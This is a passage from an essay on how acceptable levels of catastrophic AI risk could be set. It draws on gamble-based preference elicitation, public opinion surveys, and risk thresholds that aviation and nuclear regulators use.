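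A company can ask fewer questions by proposing a gamble to everyone and studying in detail only the people who reject it. With 100 stakeholders, it would need 100 questions if everyone accepted the first proposal, but about 8,000 in the worst case. For very large groups, Choo and colleagues give a random sampling method that studies only a small fraction of people in detail. They also prove that the number of questions must still grow in proportion to the number of people, so representatives would have to answer for the world's eight billion people.

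These counts are right only if nobody gives a wrong answer. If 5% of answers were wrong, the chance of 31 correct answers in a row would be about 20%, and a single error early in the search could lead to the wrong result. People are less consistent than that when choosing between gambles, so they would need to answer many more questions, especially about tiny risks.

The method may be most useful when no gamble satisfies everyone, because it can prove this and identify a small group, no larger than the number of options, whose demands conflict. The company then knows that it needs better options, such as stronger safeguards, and which people to consult about them. It could instead settle for the gamble that satisfies the most people, but Choo and colleagues show that finding this gamble is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

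### How much risk do people say they would accept?

Surveys could help representatives learn what the public wants, but many measure only how likely people think a catastrophe is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters who didn't name AI may still find the risk unacceptable, but feel unable to affect it or have more urgent problems.

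The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half of 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The question is close to a standard gamble, and the result puts the typical person's tolerance at around 1%. By the life-expectancy calculation described earlier, 20 extra years would be worth a risk of up to 33%. Either most people don't value their lives in that way, or they care about more than their own survival.

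The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Suppose the benefits would be the same but arrive ten years later. Someone who prefers to wait must give the delayed benefits a utility of at least 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955, so they would accept at most a 4.5% risk to get the benefits ten years sooner. This upper limit is useful, but it doesn't distinguish someone who would accept a 4% risk from someone who would accept none.

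Finally, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. This is hard to reconcile with the answers about a 1% risk. If the half who didn't refuse that risk would accept it, at least 44% of people both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe. They may have been thinking of everyday AI products in one question and a once-in-history bargain in the other. A government using this survey to set a risk limit would get a very different limit depending on which question it used.

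Americans seem divided about whether to build AI at all. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits. The statement doesn't specify a level of risk, so those who disagreed might accept a one-in-ten risk or only a one-in-a-billion risk.

### Limits set by regulators

Nuclear and aviation regulators set limits without measuring any official's utilities. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to the usual explanation, engineers derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten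 million flight-hours. Engineers divided that rate among roughly a hundred possible catastrophic failures, which gives one in a billion for each.

In 1986, the American nuclear regulator set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Choosing 0.1% rather than 1% was as much a value judgement as an executive's risk tolerance is. But the regulator consulted the public first, and elected politicians could have overruled it. For similar reasons, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI.

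Copying the existing risk limits would not work, because most of them cap the risk to each individual. The table applies three of them to everyone on Earth, assuming that a catastrophe kills people at random.

| Standard | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million | Yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear risk is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 80% | 1 in 10,000 |
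| British nuclear risk is "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.8% | 1 in a million |
| Noetel's figure for deaths in commercial aviation | 150 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 53 million |

No sensible government would allow an 80% yearly chance of a million deaths, even though each person's risk would be only one in 10,000. The British limits were written for plants that endanger a small part of the population. Even the "broadly acceptable" level looks high when it applies to everyone, because it implies 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calculates the same number for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat the figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

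An AI regulator would therefore need a separate limit for each size of catastrophe, allowing lower probabilities for larger death tolls. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds in other industries usually combine several levels of harm and probability in this way.

Governments can also weaken limits when they want something built quickly. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, Guerra and Khlaaf examine initiatives to relax long-established nuclear safety thresholds so that new plants can open sooner. A government that believed it was racing China could do the same with AI. Its own voters could punish it for that, but people in Lagos or Dhaka would face the same risk of catastrophe and couldn't vote it out.
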